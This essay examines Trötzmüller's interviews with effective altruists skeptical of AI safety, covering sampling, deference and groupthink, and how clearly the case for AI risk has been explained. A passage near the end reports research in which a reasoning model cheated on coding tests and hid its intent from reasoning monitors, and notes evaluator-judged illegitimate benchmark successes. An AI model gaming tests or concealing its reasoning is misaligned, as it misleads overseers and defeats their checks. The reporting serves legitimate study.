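# Epistemic and community objections in Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews with effective altruists skeptical of AI safety

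## What did Trötzmüller ask, and what can 22 interviews show?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists malaria nets, pandemic prevention, the campaign against factory farming and research on AI among its projects. Members, who call themselves EAs, choose such different projects using the same rule of thumb, which is to look for problems that are large, that people can make progress on, and that others neglect.

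AI is on the list mainly because of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines this as anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroy most of its potential. Many EAs fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, would pose such a risk because people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In late 2022, EAs rated AI risk and global poverty about equally as causes. The most involved members ranked AI first, while less involved members still ranked poverty first.

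In *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) collected the objections of 22 effective altruists (EAs) who doubted the risk from AI or thought the movement overemphasized it. The post was published on 18 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Trötzmüller, an entrepreneur, was president of EA Austria in 2021 and co-founded the EA group in Graz. Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and began the project believing that AGI posed a substantial existential risk this century. That view was largely unchanged by the end, and Trötzmüller found only a few of the arguments convincing.

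Trötzmüller got the idea for the interviews from casual conversations, in which many EAs turned out to doubt the importance of AI safety. Some had reasoned it through quite well. Others, in his judgment, repeated points that someone had already refuted, had never come across the refutation, and had stopped thinking about the matter. He therefore started the interviews already believing that a good part of the skepticism comes from poor communication. His advice to readers reflects this belief, since he suggests looking behind each argument for a hint about how to explain AI safety better. That is a sensible way to use a mistaken argument, but readers who suspect that some of the objections are correct will want to read them differently.

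### Who got an interview

Trötzmüller built the interviews around two questions, which also served to screen the volunteers:

- Can the development of general AI plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside bad actors who use AI as a tool on purpose?
- Is AI safety overrated within EA as a cause area?

Trötzmüller interviewed only people who answered no to the extinction question or yes to the overrated question. Someone who thinks that AGI could well kill everyone, but that EA already puts enough effort into that risk, would therefore qualify. The extinction question is also narrower than Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects. Answers to the overrated question depend on how highly each person believes EA rates AI safety, which interviewees may have judged very differently.

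The volunteers came from the r/EffectiveAltruism forum on Reddit, the movement's Facebook group, and two Slack workspaces, one for organizers of EA groups and one for EA Germany. In the invitation, whose rough wording he gives, Trötzmüller asked whether people had heard of existential risk from advanced AI, whether they thought the risk was "small or negligible", and whether they found the concerns overblown. He then said the project was looking for EAs who believed that AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown".

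In the comments under the post, Vaidehi Agarwalla asked whether this wording had skewed the sample by leaving out people who worry a lot about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans want) but think current approaches to it have little chance of working. Such people might well doubt the value of AI safety work, but the invitation doesn't describe them. Another commenter, thecommexokid, identified as one of them, saying that the risk is high and that nothing short of a cultural upheaval in the whole developed world would help.

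In reply, Trötzmüller conceded more than Agarwalla had asked. He said the sample was "biased in many ways" because of where he recruited, time zones that ruled out some interviews, people who answered too late, and a switch from Reddit to Facebook partway through. He also warned against treating it as representative, because he had aimed for a wide variety of arguments. But the invitation had not excluded everyone of the kind Agarwalla described. Some interviewees worried about alignment and doubted the current approaches, and quite a few worried about alignment but did not want more resources to go to it.

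In the same reply in the comments, Trötzmüller says that "a lot" of the interviewees had said yes to the extinction question. This is probably the most important fact about the sample, and it is easy to miss there. He had planned to publish figures for both questions but gave up because most people kept returning to the extinction question, in complicated ways, when they discussed whether EA overrates AI safety. So "skeptical" in the title covers both people who find the danger far-fetched and people who accept it but object to what EA does about it.

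The sample has another gap, which no commenter raised. All the channels cater to people interested in EA, so someone who had left the movement over its turn toward AI was less likely to see the invitation. If many people left for that reason, the sample may lack the sharpest critics.

### How much the interviewees knew

Trötzmüller reports three things about the interviewees:

- **Weekly time on EA**, including any high-impact job, reading, thinking and meeting other EAs: an hour or less for 30%, two to five hours for 35%, more than five for 20%, and more than 20 for 15%.
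- **Total time ever spent on AI safety**, whether reading, thinking, talking or listening: under 10 hours for 10%, 10 to 50 hours for 50%, 100 to 150 hours for 25%, and 150 hours or more for 15%.
- **Professional work with AI or machine learning**: none for 55%, a small part of the job for 20%, and a clear yes for 25%, among them an AI developer, a data scientist, an AI entrepreneur and a doctoral student in computational neuroscience.

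The figures are all multiples of five, but each of the 22 people makes up about 4.5%, so only the 50% can be an exact share. Either Trötzmüller rounded to the nearest five, or the figures cover only 20 of the 22. This makes little practical difference, because 15% is three people and 10% is two in both cases. The bands for AI safety also skip from 50 hours to 100 and still add up to 100%, which suggests that nobody fell in between or that the form had no such option.

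Denise Melchin, commenting the day after publication, found the arguments very mixed in strength. Melchin wrote that if the purpose was to find good arguments, it might have been better to interview people with more exposure to the case for AI risk. But Melchin also thought it useful to know where a diverse set of EAs stood, especially for people who build AI safety communities. The time interviewees had spent on the subject partly supports Melchin's point about exposure. Three in five had spent 50 hours or less, while Trötzmüller's own 150 hours would have fallen in the top band.

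But two in five (eight or nine people) had spent 100 hours or more, and nearly half did at least some work with AI, so many of the interviewees were not novices. The main problem is that the quotations come with no information about the speakers, so a reader cannot check whether the weak arguments come from the people who had read least.

### How to read the quotations

The body of the post consists of quotations, most of them direct and lightly edited. Where an interviewee rambled, Trötzmüller proposed a shorter version and asked the person to approve it. The post leaves out general arguments about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, unless they bear on AI safety. It includes interviewees' arguments against their own position only where they help to explain that position.

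Trötzmüller raised counterarguments where that helped to bring out a position, but did not set out to debate or persuade anyone. The post prints some of these questions in brackets, which helps readers see which ideas came from whom. In one exchange about status, for example, Trötzmüller suggests the phrase "motivated reasoning" (using one's intelligence to justify a conclusion one already wants), and the interviewee agrees to it. Quoting that passage as a spontaneous accusation would slightly overstate it.

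The quotations fall into two parts. Part 1 has 20 headings and gives reasons to think existential risk from AGI implausible. Nearly all of them are technical: progress will be slow, machines lack some missing ingredient, people can just switch the thing off. Part 2 has 17 headings and gives reasons to think AI safety overrated within EA. Most of the objections about how EAs form and argue for their belief in AI risk are there, under headings such as these:

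- "Concerns about community, epistemics and ideology", on dependence on a few thinkers, status, and loss of objectivity
- "We might push too many people into the AI safety field", on career pressure
- "I want more evidence"
- "AI safety research is not communicated clearly enough for me to be convinced"
- "Investing great resources requires a great justification"
- "We need a better Theory of Change", that is, a step-by-step account of how the work is supposed to reduce the risk
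- "EA might not be the best platform for this", on the conflict of interest when AI researchers ask a charitable movement to fund AI research

Two more objections belong with them, although their headings don't show it. "Long timelines mean we should invest less" includes a complaint about an unspoken assumption that AGI will arrive within about 30 to 60 years. "People are not alarmed", in Part 1, is an argument from what other people believe.

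Trötzmüller warns against judging how common an objection was by the number of quotations under its heading. There are eight quotations under the heading on community and one under the heading on theory of change, but all the points under a heading may come from one talkative person, or each from a different one. Nobody counted how often an argument came up. A commenter called jacobpfau asked which arguments were most common, which were the interviewees' cruxes (the points on which their conclusion depended), and which appealed only to people with little knowledge of the field, but nobody in the thread answered.

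### What a sample of this size can catch

The interviews are still useful as a search for objections, because even a small sample can find common ones. Suppose that a share *p* of a group holds some objection, and that the interviewees are independent random draws from the group. The chance that at least one of *n* interviewees holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example that 14 interviews have a 95% chance of turning up an idea that one person in five would mention. With 22 interviews, the chance rises to 99%. For an objection that one person in ten would raise, it is 90%, for one in twenty 68%, and for one in fifty only 36%.

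So the post probably contains most of the objections that were widespread among the kind of EA who would answer such an invitation. The claim has to be limited to that group because the formula assumes random sampling and Trötzmüller interviewed volunteers. The formula also counts an objection as found only if the people who hold it voice it, and the interview format encouraged people to do so. Weller and colleagues analyzed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or the qualities of a good leader. Ten people produced 95% of the most prominent items when they listed exhaustively, but only 53% when each list stopped at three answers. A long conversation with follow-up questions is closer to the exhaustive list.

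The catalogue's completeness is more doubtful. Interview researchers use the term saturation for the point at which further interviews bring few or no new themes. The systematic review *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) found that studies typically reached it after 9 to 17 interviews, especially when the interviewees were similar and the questions narrowly defined. Trötzmüller did 22, but he wanted a very broad overview, and his interviewees included a translator and someone who works with patients as well as AI developers. Weller and colleagues, who defined saturation as less than one new item per additional person, needed a median of 75 interviews, and as many as 194 for one topic. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend that a study say in advance how it will decide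 when to stop. The post gives no such rule. It would be unfair to hold a forum post to the standards of a journal, but an objection's absence from the list is very weak evidence that no EAs hold it.

The post doesn't show how many EAs hold a given objection, and a tally of the interviews would not have helped much. If the 22 interviewees had been a random sample of skeptical EAs and 11 had raised an objection, the share of all skeptical EAs who held it could still plausibly have been anywhere from about 30% to about 70%. The interviewees were not a random sample, and there was no comparison group, since nobody who accepted both the risk and its priority took part. Roddy MacSween suggested in the comments that skeptical and worried EAs each rank the arguments so the rankings could be compared. That would at least have shown which objections each group takes seriously.

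The interviews are much better evidence for the truth of some objections than of others. Someone who says that nobody has explained AI safety research clearly enough is a good witness, at least to their own case, because they are the audience and they did not understand. But when an interviewee says that other EAs believe in AI risk for the status it brings, they are making a claim about other people's motives. More interviews with skeptics would show how many suspect this, but finding out whether they are right requires studying the EAs who believe in AI risk.

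## Do effective altruists believe in AI risk because people around them do?

Effective altruists probably believe in AI risk partly because people around them do, though no study has measured how much. Surveys since 2022 show that many EAs rely on other people's views about AI, and that the most involved members worry more than the rest. Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees suspected this kind of influence and took it as a sign that the movement had gone wrong. But the most involved members would also worry more if the arguments were good and they had heard more of them.

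### What the interviewees suspected

Two convenient labels for these suspicions are "deference" (holding a view because someone else does, without checking the reasons) and "groupthink" (agreeing more from a wish to fit in than because of the evidence). Trötzmüller used neither as a heading, and the interviewees had several different mechanisms in mind.

One interviewee worried that the belief in AI risk is "traceable back to a few thinkers that EA respect a lot", naming Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) whose writing introduced many EAs to the subject. This interviewee accepted that AGI carries some risk but suspected an "echo chamber", because people outside EA did not seem to reach the same belief on their own. A harsher comment was that the AI safety community looks like "a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky", mainly because it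 resembled other cults the speaker had seen.

Other interviewees question AI safety researchers' sense of proportion. One calls AI safety "the perfect mind virus for people in tech", who get to believe that their daily work is the most important thing in history. Another compares people in the field to medical students, who "often think they have some of the diseases they are studying". People can exaggerate a problem in good faith because they think about it all day, and this can happen to malaria researchers too. The difference is that outsiders can count malaria deaths and correct researchers who exaggerate.

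The most detailed accusation, about status, comes from an interviewee who said that fear makes AI risk feel important, that working on it brings prestige, and that people then use their intelligence to justify what they are already doing. After so much time and effort, the interviewee said, "you dont want to be in a position to admit" that the problem is not so serious.

Money is a separate motive for favoring AI work. One interviewee had grown suspicious of EA because people in AI research were asking a charitable movement to put "mounds of money" into their own field, but became less suspicious after meeting EAs who had nothing to gain from AI research. Under Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), a commenter called Vaipan worried that someone who is struggling to find a job and sees funders favoring AI may switch to it "out of necessity instead of conviction".

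Another interviewee feared that concern about AGI could become "another way for the developed world and rich people to prioritize their own causes". They reasoned that AGI will more likely come from rich countries, so the money would go there and not to people who are suffering now. The interviewee did not get this impression from EAs at the time but worried about later misuse. This objection is about what the belief in AI risk might lead to, so it could be right even if every EA had reached that belief by careful reasoning.

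Another objection concerned the pressure to enter the field. According to two of the quotations, the way EAs talk about AI draws people into AI safety who would do better elsewhere, and there are too few positions for them. Those people may then feel guilty and think "if I'm not working on AI then I am not contributing". One interviewee granted that the urgency would make sense if existential risk from AI could arrive within 10 years. The pressure can hurt people whether or not AI is dangerous, but it may also affect their beliefs, because someone who has given up another career for AI safety has a strong reason not to find out that the danger is small.

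### How much a shared source matters

Suppose that the belief really does go back to a few thinkers. How much less should anyone trust it?

Here is an example with purely illustrative numbers. Someone starts out giving the claim that AI poses a serious existential risk odds of 1 to 99, which is a probability of 1%. This person then learns that five thoughtful people believe the claim. Assume that each of them is four times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by 4 for every independent judgement:

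- Five independent judgements: 1/99 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1024/99, or about 91%.
- One judgement and four copies of it: 1/99 × 4 = 4/99, or about 4%.

If the five opinions come from two independent sources, the result is about 14%, and with three it is about 39%. So a listener who mistakes copies for independent judgements can become nearly certain based on one person's opinion.

Copying makes a headcount weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Even with four copies, the probability rose from 1% to 4%, because the original judgement still counted as evidence. If the original thinker were a hundred times as likely to believe the claim if it was true as if it was false, that judgement would raise the probability to about 50%, however many people repeated it. People also seldom copy a judgement completely. Someone who reads Bostrom's argument, looks for flaws and finds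 none adds some evidence, though less than someone who arrived at the argument alone.

The same arithmetic applies to the objections about status and money. If people would believe in AI risk for the prestige or the salary whether or not the risk was real, their belief is equally likely in both cases, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 1 to 99. By itself, an accusation of bad motives can at most make the believers' testimony worthless as evidence. A reader can still check the arguments for AI risk, regardless of why anyone made them.

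Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warned that EAs might be counting the same opinions more than once when they estimate how long it will take until AGI exists. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote a date have worked one out, and that they treat each other's dates as independent when all the knowledge comes from perhaps ten people. This would make them too confident, and groups who mostly talk to each other would drift toward the same date for no good reason. Clarke asked people to state whom they defer to.

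A commenter called Emrik argued that people who think they are responding to technical reasons are often using those reasons as an excuse to defer to the speaker. The reasons are also filtered, since the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, remembered that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they cited smart people they trusted. Gaensbauer managed to ask some of those smart people, who cited other smart people and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. Gaensbauer no longer remembers the threshold but does remember that AI reached it about a year later, so a belief can spread in the way the interviewees feared and still be correct.

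### Skeptics rely on other people too

Some interviewees themselves appeal to what others think. Under the heading "People are not alarmed", Trötzmüller quotes the observations that most of the public is relaxed about AI and that 41% of AI researchers think safety already gets enough attention. The same section includes the argument that even most AI safety researchers expect to solve the problem in time, so "the small group of doomsayers might be wrong".

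These are counts of people who hold a view, and they too are weaker evidence if those people copied their judgements from one another. The public's lack of worry is very weak evidence because, as the interviewee who mentioned it also said, most people don't think about AI risk at all. AI researchers know much more, but 41% is a minority, so most of them did not say that safety gets enough attention. Eli Rose added in the comments that technical researchers work on making local progress, which is a different job from forecasting where the whole field will go.

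A commenter called Quadratic Reciprocity said they had been a skeptic of this kind. Most people they knew who understood machine learning better than they did were unconcerned about existential risk, "so probably it wasn't a big deal".

Other interviewees deferred to AI safety researchers. One accepted that AI is an existential threat but expected the "amazing people" already in the field to prevent it, adding "I have a lot of faith in them". According to a commenter called levin, this belief keeps people out of AI safety work even when they disagree with nearly every other objection in the post. The interviewees who complained about a cult also judged the field by its people, but they did not trust them.

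Deference therefore can't explain why believers and skeptics disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought worried and skeptical forecasters together and found that both groups would consider it highly informative if their peers changed their minds.

### Whom EAs say they defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a closely related forum, ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), they most often named themselves, meaning their independent impression (the view a person reaches from the arguments alone), or Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

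This partly supports the interviewee's suspicion about Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The names are mostly different, since Yudkowsky appeared only in the second group and Bostrom in neither. But there were few names, and not all were independent. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who listed all three had named something closer to one source than three.

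The survey has weaknesses. Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the 91 respondents may not resemble other forum users, let alone EAs in general. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they needed to check a view before it counted as an independent impression rather than deference. And they may have wanted to look independent. Clarke suspected that people with their own views had more reason to respond, "because it's cool to say you have inside views or something". The commenter jtm thought that even anonymous respondents might dislike admitting to themselves that they had no view of their own, and proposed reading the results as an answer to the question "Who do people claim to defer to?"

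Most of this would make EAs look more independent than they are. Clarke also raised the possibility that some of the less popular names on the list may themselves defer to the popular ones, which would have the same effect. EAs therefore probably depend on a few people more than the survey measured, at least for timelines. It is less clear whether this is also true of the belief that AGI is dangerous, because someone can take a date from Cotra and still have examined the case for danger themselves.

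### Why the most involved EAs worry most

The 2024 EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities published in December 2025, reached many more people. About 1,850 of them rated how much of EA's resources each cause should get. According to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the organization's summary, AI risk and global health received the highest ratings.

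Respondents' self-reported engagement with EA predicted their priorities better than their age, gender, ethnicity, student status or year of joining. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher and global health lower than the others. They wanted about 39% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with about 30% among less engaged respondents. They also rated animal welfare higher, so they have not simply converged on AI.

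Persuasion could explain this link between engagement and worry, since people who spend more time in EA hear more of the case for AI risk, and if the case is good, more of them will accept it. Conformity could also explain it, if these people pick up the opinions of those around them. The link could even appear without anyone changing their mind, if skeptics left or never became very involved while believers stayed. A single survey can't tell these explanations apart, because under all of them the more engaged people would be more worried.

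Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of those had moved toward the long-term future and existential risk. Since nearly a quarter of all respondents had made that move, the departure of skeptics can't fully explain why these concerns are common among EAs. The survey doesn't show whether arguments or the people around them changed their minds.

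The evidence on whether skeptics leave EA is mixed. In 2024, respondents' intention to stay in EA hardly varied with how highly they rated AI risk, which suggests that skeptics were not about to leave in large numbers, but people who had already left were unlikely to be in the data. Under Barnes's post, a commenter called lilly reported that global health EAs at conferences sometimes gave the impression that "we're not sure this place is really for us anymore". They can leave easily, since most global health work is outside EA. *The soul of EA is in trouble* also describes a growing trend of people dropping the EA label and identifying only as people who work on AI safety, and their exit would make the remaining EAs look less worried about AI risk.

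*University EA groups need fixing*, by a former president of Columbia University's EA group, describes all these processes. As a new member, the student went to a conference and then to a retreat where almost everyone called AI safety the most important cause. The student knew not to shift too far after any single conversation but came home convinced anyway, as one would expect from the example of the five judgements if someone counts every voice separately. The student received social rewards for expressing this belief in EA circles and had to explain themselves when they later doubted it.

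As president, the student then asked five people at the end of an introductory course which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. The student urged the two who said AI safety, neither of whom had any background in AI, to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. A few years of this would fill a group with people who worry about AI, even if the course persuaded nobody. This is one disillusioned person's account, and the writer admits that its tone is aggressive. The writer also suspects that course leaders matter less than the post implies, because most people who become highly engaged already had a worldview that fit.

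In the 2024 survey, people who gave AI risk a high priority were also less inclined than others to want EA to defer to mainstream experts. This counts against an interviewee's remark that longtermists differ from others in their "willingness to put trust in expert opinion". But it doesn't show that people who prioritize AI risk think for themselves, because they could ignore mainstream experts and still take all their AI timelines from Cotra. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's 2022 post, used "anti-deference" for the habit of rejecting experts because their views contradict the dominant ones in EA, and thought it could be as tribal as deference.

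### What insiders say about the pressure

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, replied to the Columbia post, and a commenter under Barnes's post quoted the reply at length. MacAskill had also experienced what felt like "social pressure to have particular beliefs", including high estimates of existential risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he might hold very different ones if he had been in a different social environment. He thought the problem could be worse in local groups, where it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

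MacAskill is a credible source because he supports the cause, and called for significantly more resources for AI safety in the same comment. His account makes it hard to deny that the pressure exists, but it doesn't establish how many people believe in AI risk because of it. Whatever pressure there was had not persuaded most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute with close ties to EA. MacAskill wrote that they were fairly skeptical of existential risk from AI, and that core researchers are often more uncertain than one would guess from "the vibe".

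Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, give some idea of how many EAs object to the movement's focus on AI. They surveyed 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 and invited all of them, satisfied or not, to give reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. Of the 304 who did, 16% (about 49 people, or 12% of the whole sample) named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason.

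Objecting to how much attention AI gets is different from suspecting that others believe in the risk out of conformity. Moss and colleagues had a separate category for groupthink, overconfidence and unwarranted deference. Highly engaged respondents, who see the most of the community, were more likely than others to call these problems very important. Moss remarked in the comments that much of the community had historically been "extremely deferential to core EA orgs".

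Some AI safety experts take the risk seriously but have concerns similar to those of Trötzmüller's interviewees about the influence of a few thinkers and of money. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought many people in the field do not think enough for themselves. One expert, Alex Turner, worried about "hero worship" of thinkers such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, and another, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realizing it. Eight found the field too insular. Three found it too close to the leading AI companies, where researchers may have an interest in their employer's success.

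McLean also met more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field is a cult. Seven of the experts accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. They disagreed about whether the first human-level AI will resemble today's language models, with seven saying roughly yes and four roughly no.

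But some of the variety came from the method. McLean chose participants partly for their diversity of opinion and asked them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, so we can't tell from the interviews how much they normally defer. All of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews left out the organization closest to Yudkowsky and the people most directly targeted by the complaint about a cult.

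## Were the arguments badly explained, or built on unexamined assumptions?

Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees had tried to judge the arguments for AI risk themselves and were dissatisfied, for three reasons. Some could not find a clear explanation of the danger or of the research meant to prevent it. Others understood the argument but wanted evidence for it. And some thought it relied on unstated assumptions. Better writing would help the first group most. It can't supply missing evidence, and it may only make weak assumptions easier to spot.

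### What the interviewees could not find

One interviewee compared AI safety with climate science, where scientists can explain the mechanisms in detail. In AI safety this person heard only analogies, such as the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that keeps making paperclips until it has turned everything into them. The interviewee wanted researchers to publicize their technical approaches or, if the field did not yet have well-defined problems or equations, to say so publicly.

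Another interviewee, who donates through GiveWell, expected the public case for AI safety projects to be as clear as GiveWell's published research on charities. This person said, "I don't want to read short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky any more".

A commenter called niplav replied that rigorous texts existed but were not the ones people shared most. niplav cited Cotra's report on timelines, Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, to a lesser extent, *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yet niplav kept meeting curious EAs who had read only two of Yudkowsky's bleakest posts. niplav understood why, since few skeptics will read a report of more than 100 pages.

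This answers only part of the complaint. The works on niplav's list explain why AI might be dangerous and when it might arrive. None of them explains what a particular research project would achieve with a donor's money, as a GiveWell report does for a charity.

Quadratic Reciprocity, the former skeptic who had trusted unconcerned machine learning experts, found Yudkowsky's stories unpersuasive because they usually didn't use machine learning concepts. The commenter didn't dispute the abstract arguments, but suspected that the danger depended on technical details they didn't know. They thought a short post by Cotra about modern deep learning would have persuaded them.

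Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist and volunteer at EA Finland, knew machine learning well but could not recognize it in what EAs said about AI. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes looking up a recommended researcher and finding *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which seemed to list good practices that anyone in her job already knew. For a while she believed that "AI" had two meanings. At work it meant limited software that needed data, and in EA it meant something very powerful that apparently needed only enough computation.

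Hyvärinen finished *Superintelligence* in 2021 and took AI risk less seriously afterwards, partly because Bostrom discusses borrowing values from AIs that aliens in other universes might build. She found *Human Compatible* far more credible. She then joined an introductory course on AI safety and asked participants who already knew machine learning what had convinced them. All three who answered said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. The book had therefore helped persuade three other specialists, though people it put off for good would be unlikely to take a safety course.

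In a reply to the essay, the course's designer admitted to often being frustrated by "how badly the alignment community has explained the problem", and found neither book very persuasive. The designer also corrected a passage in the course material that had bothered Hyvärinen. It had described an AI system as deceiving its human evaluators, but she thought the evaluators were just bad at labeling images.

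Even so, clearer explanations would not have been enough for Hyvärinen. By the end she could explain why a superintelligent system would not pick up human values automatically, but she still had no settled view on whether AI safety mattered. She thought fear was part of the reason, because if AI risk turned out to be unimportant, EA would have made a huge mistake and she might have to leave a movement she liked.

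### Had the skeptics missed the existing answers?

Trötzmüller suspected that some skeptics repeat refuted points because they never came across the refutation. The interviews suggest that this is true of some people at most, since two interviewees had objections that did not come from missing the usual reply. One doubted that a machine would try to prevent anyone from switching it off. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. A system that is off can't achieve anything, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. When questioned further, the interviewee accepted that an AI could carry out a plan with several steps, but denied that avoiding shutdown could be one of them in anything like current systems. The other interviewee used the term "instrumental convergence" and said it would be no problem if designers did their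 work correctly.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the same question among people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was weak (R = −0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

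Nor does it show that ignorance causes skepticism. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. They know the field's vocabulary and they worry about AI, and even such a small group can create a correlation. On a five-point scale, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether people overstate the risks. Suppose that they also scored 2.4 points higher on familiarity with the term, and that among all the other respondents familiarity had nothing to do with opinion. The correlation in the whole sample would still be about:

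−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.7 × 2.4) / (1.2 × 1.3) ≈ −0.21

Here 0.09 and 0.91 are the shares of safety researchers and others, and 1.2 and 1.3 are the standard deviations of the two scores. The 2.4 and 1.3 are guesses that fit the percentages Field published. If they are roughly right, the safety researchers alone could account for nearly the whole result.

People may also read about AI because they already worry about it. When Hyvärinen asked friends what they had read before they became convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most respondents barely knew the term for the argument.

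Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether reading changes minds because it randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, one each by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

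This is weak evidence against Trötzmüller's idea. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a general warning may not address a particular reader's objection.

### Numbers, failures and money

Some interviewees wanted evidence more than explanation. One complained that Yudkowsky and perhaps the blogger Scott Alexander "throw a lot of numbers around" that reflect belief rather than research. The complaint is fair. Field cites AI researchers whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%, and they would hardly disagree so much if anyone knew how to measure it.

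Asked whether experts agree on AI risk as they do on climate change, Eli Rose said they don't, and that AI risk isn't a field in the way climate science is. It is therefore unclear who the relevant experts are. This helps explain why the numbers are so subjective, but Rose also concedes the interviewee's point.

Subjective numbers can still be useful, since anyone who decides how much to spend on AI safety relies on some estimate of the risk, even an unwritten one. Another interviewee called the argument "Pascal's mugging", a demand to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but not all estimates of the risk are tiny. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 Q&A thread, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. He knew this was low for the field but considered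 it more than high enough to justify a lot of work. Acting on a one-in-a-thousand chance isn't unusual, since people buy insurance against less likely losses.

The complaint that is most clearly out of date is the lack of concrete failures. An interviewee asked in 2022, "Which AI things already went wrong?" *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that learned during training to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. In its reasoning, the model often wrote that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalized such thoughts, it learned to hide its intention and still cheated often.

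Cheating also turns up in tests of what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

These cases show that models do things their developers didn't intend and sometimes hide what they did. They don't show that a model could kill everyone, and they won't satisfy the interviewee who would compare a rogue AI to a nuclear arsenal "only when I see an AI destroy a city". But waiting for that evidence can't help anyone prevent the first such disaster.

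Evidence of failures also doesn't show whether AI safety work helps. An interviewee with a background in international development had seen no clear theory of change, and warned that "nice-sounding ideas without empirical backing tend to fail" and often make the problem worse. Another interviewee had a partial theory that most progress happens at companies with large resources, so funding helps only if it influences those companies, the people who join them, or regulators. On this view, small institutes would find little because they can't examine the models that matter.

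The OpenAI result is an example of how research inside a company could help. It led Baker and colleagues to advise developers against training models hard on what the models write in their reasoning, though nobody knows how much risk following this advice removes.

Outside institutes now have more access than this interviewee assumed, although companies control that access. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but a reader who, like the GiveWell donor, wants to check the reasoning still can't check all of it.

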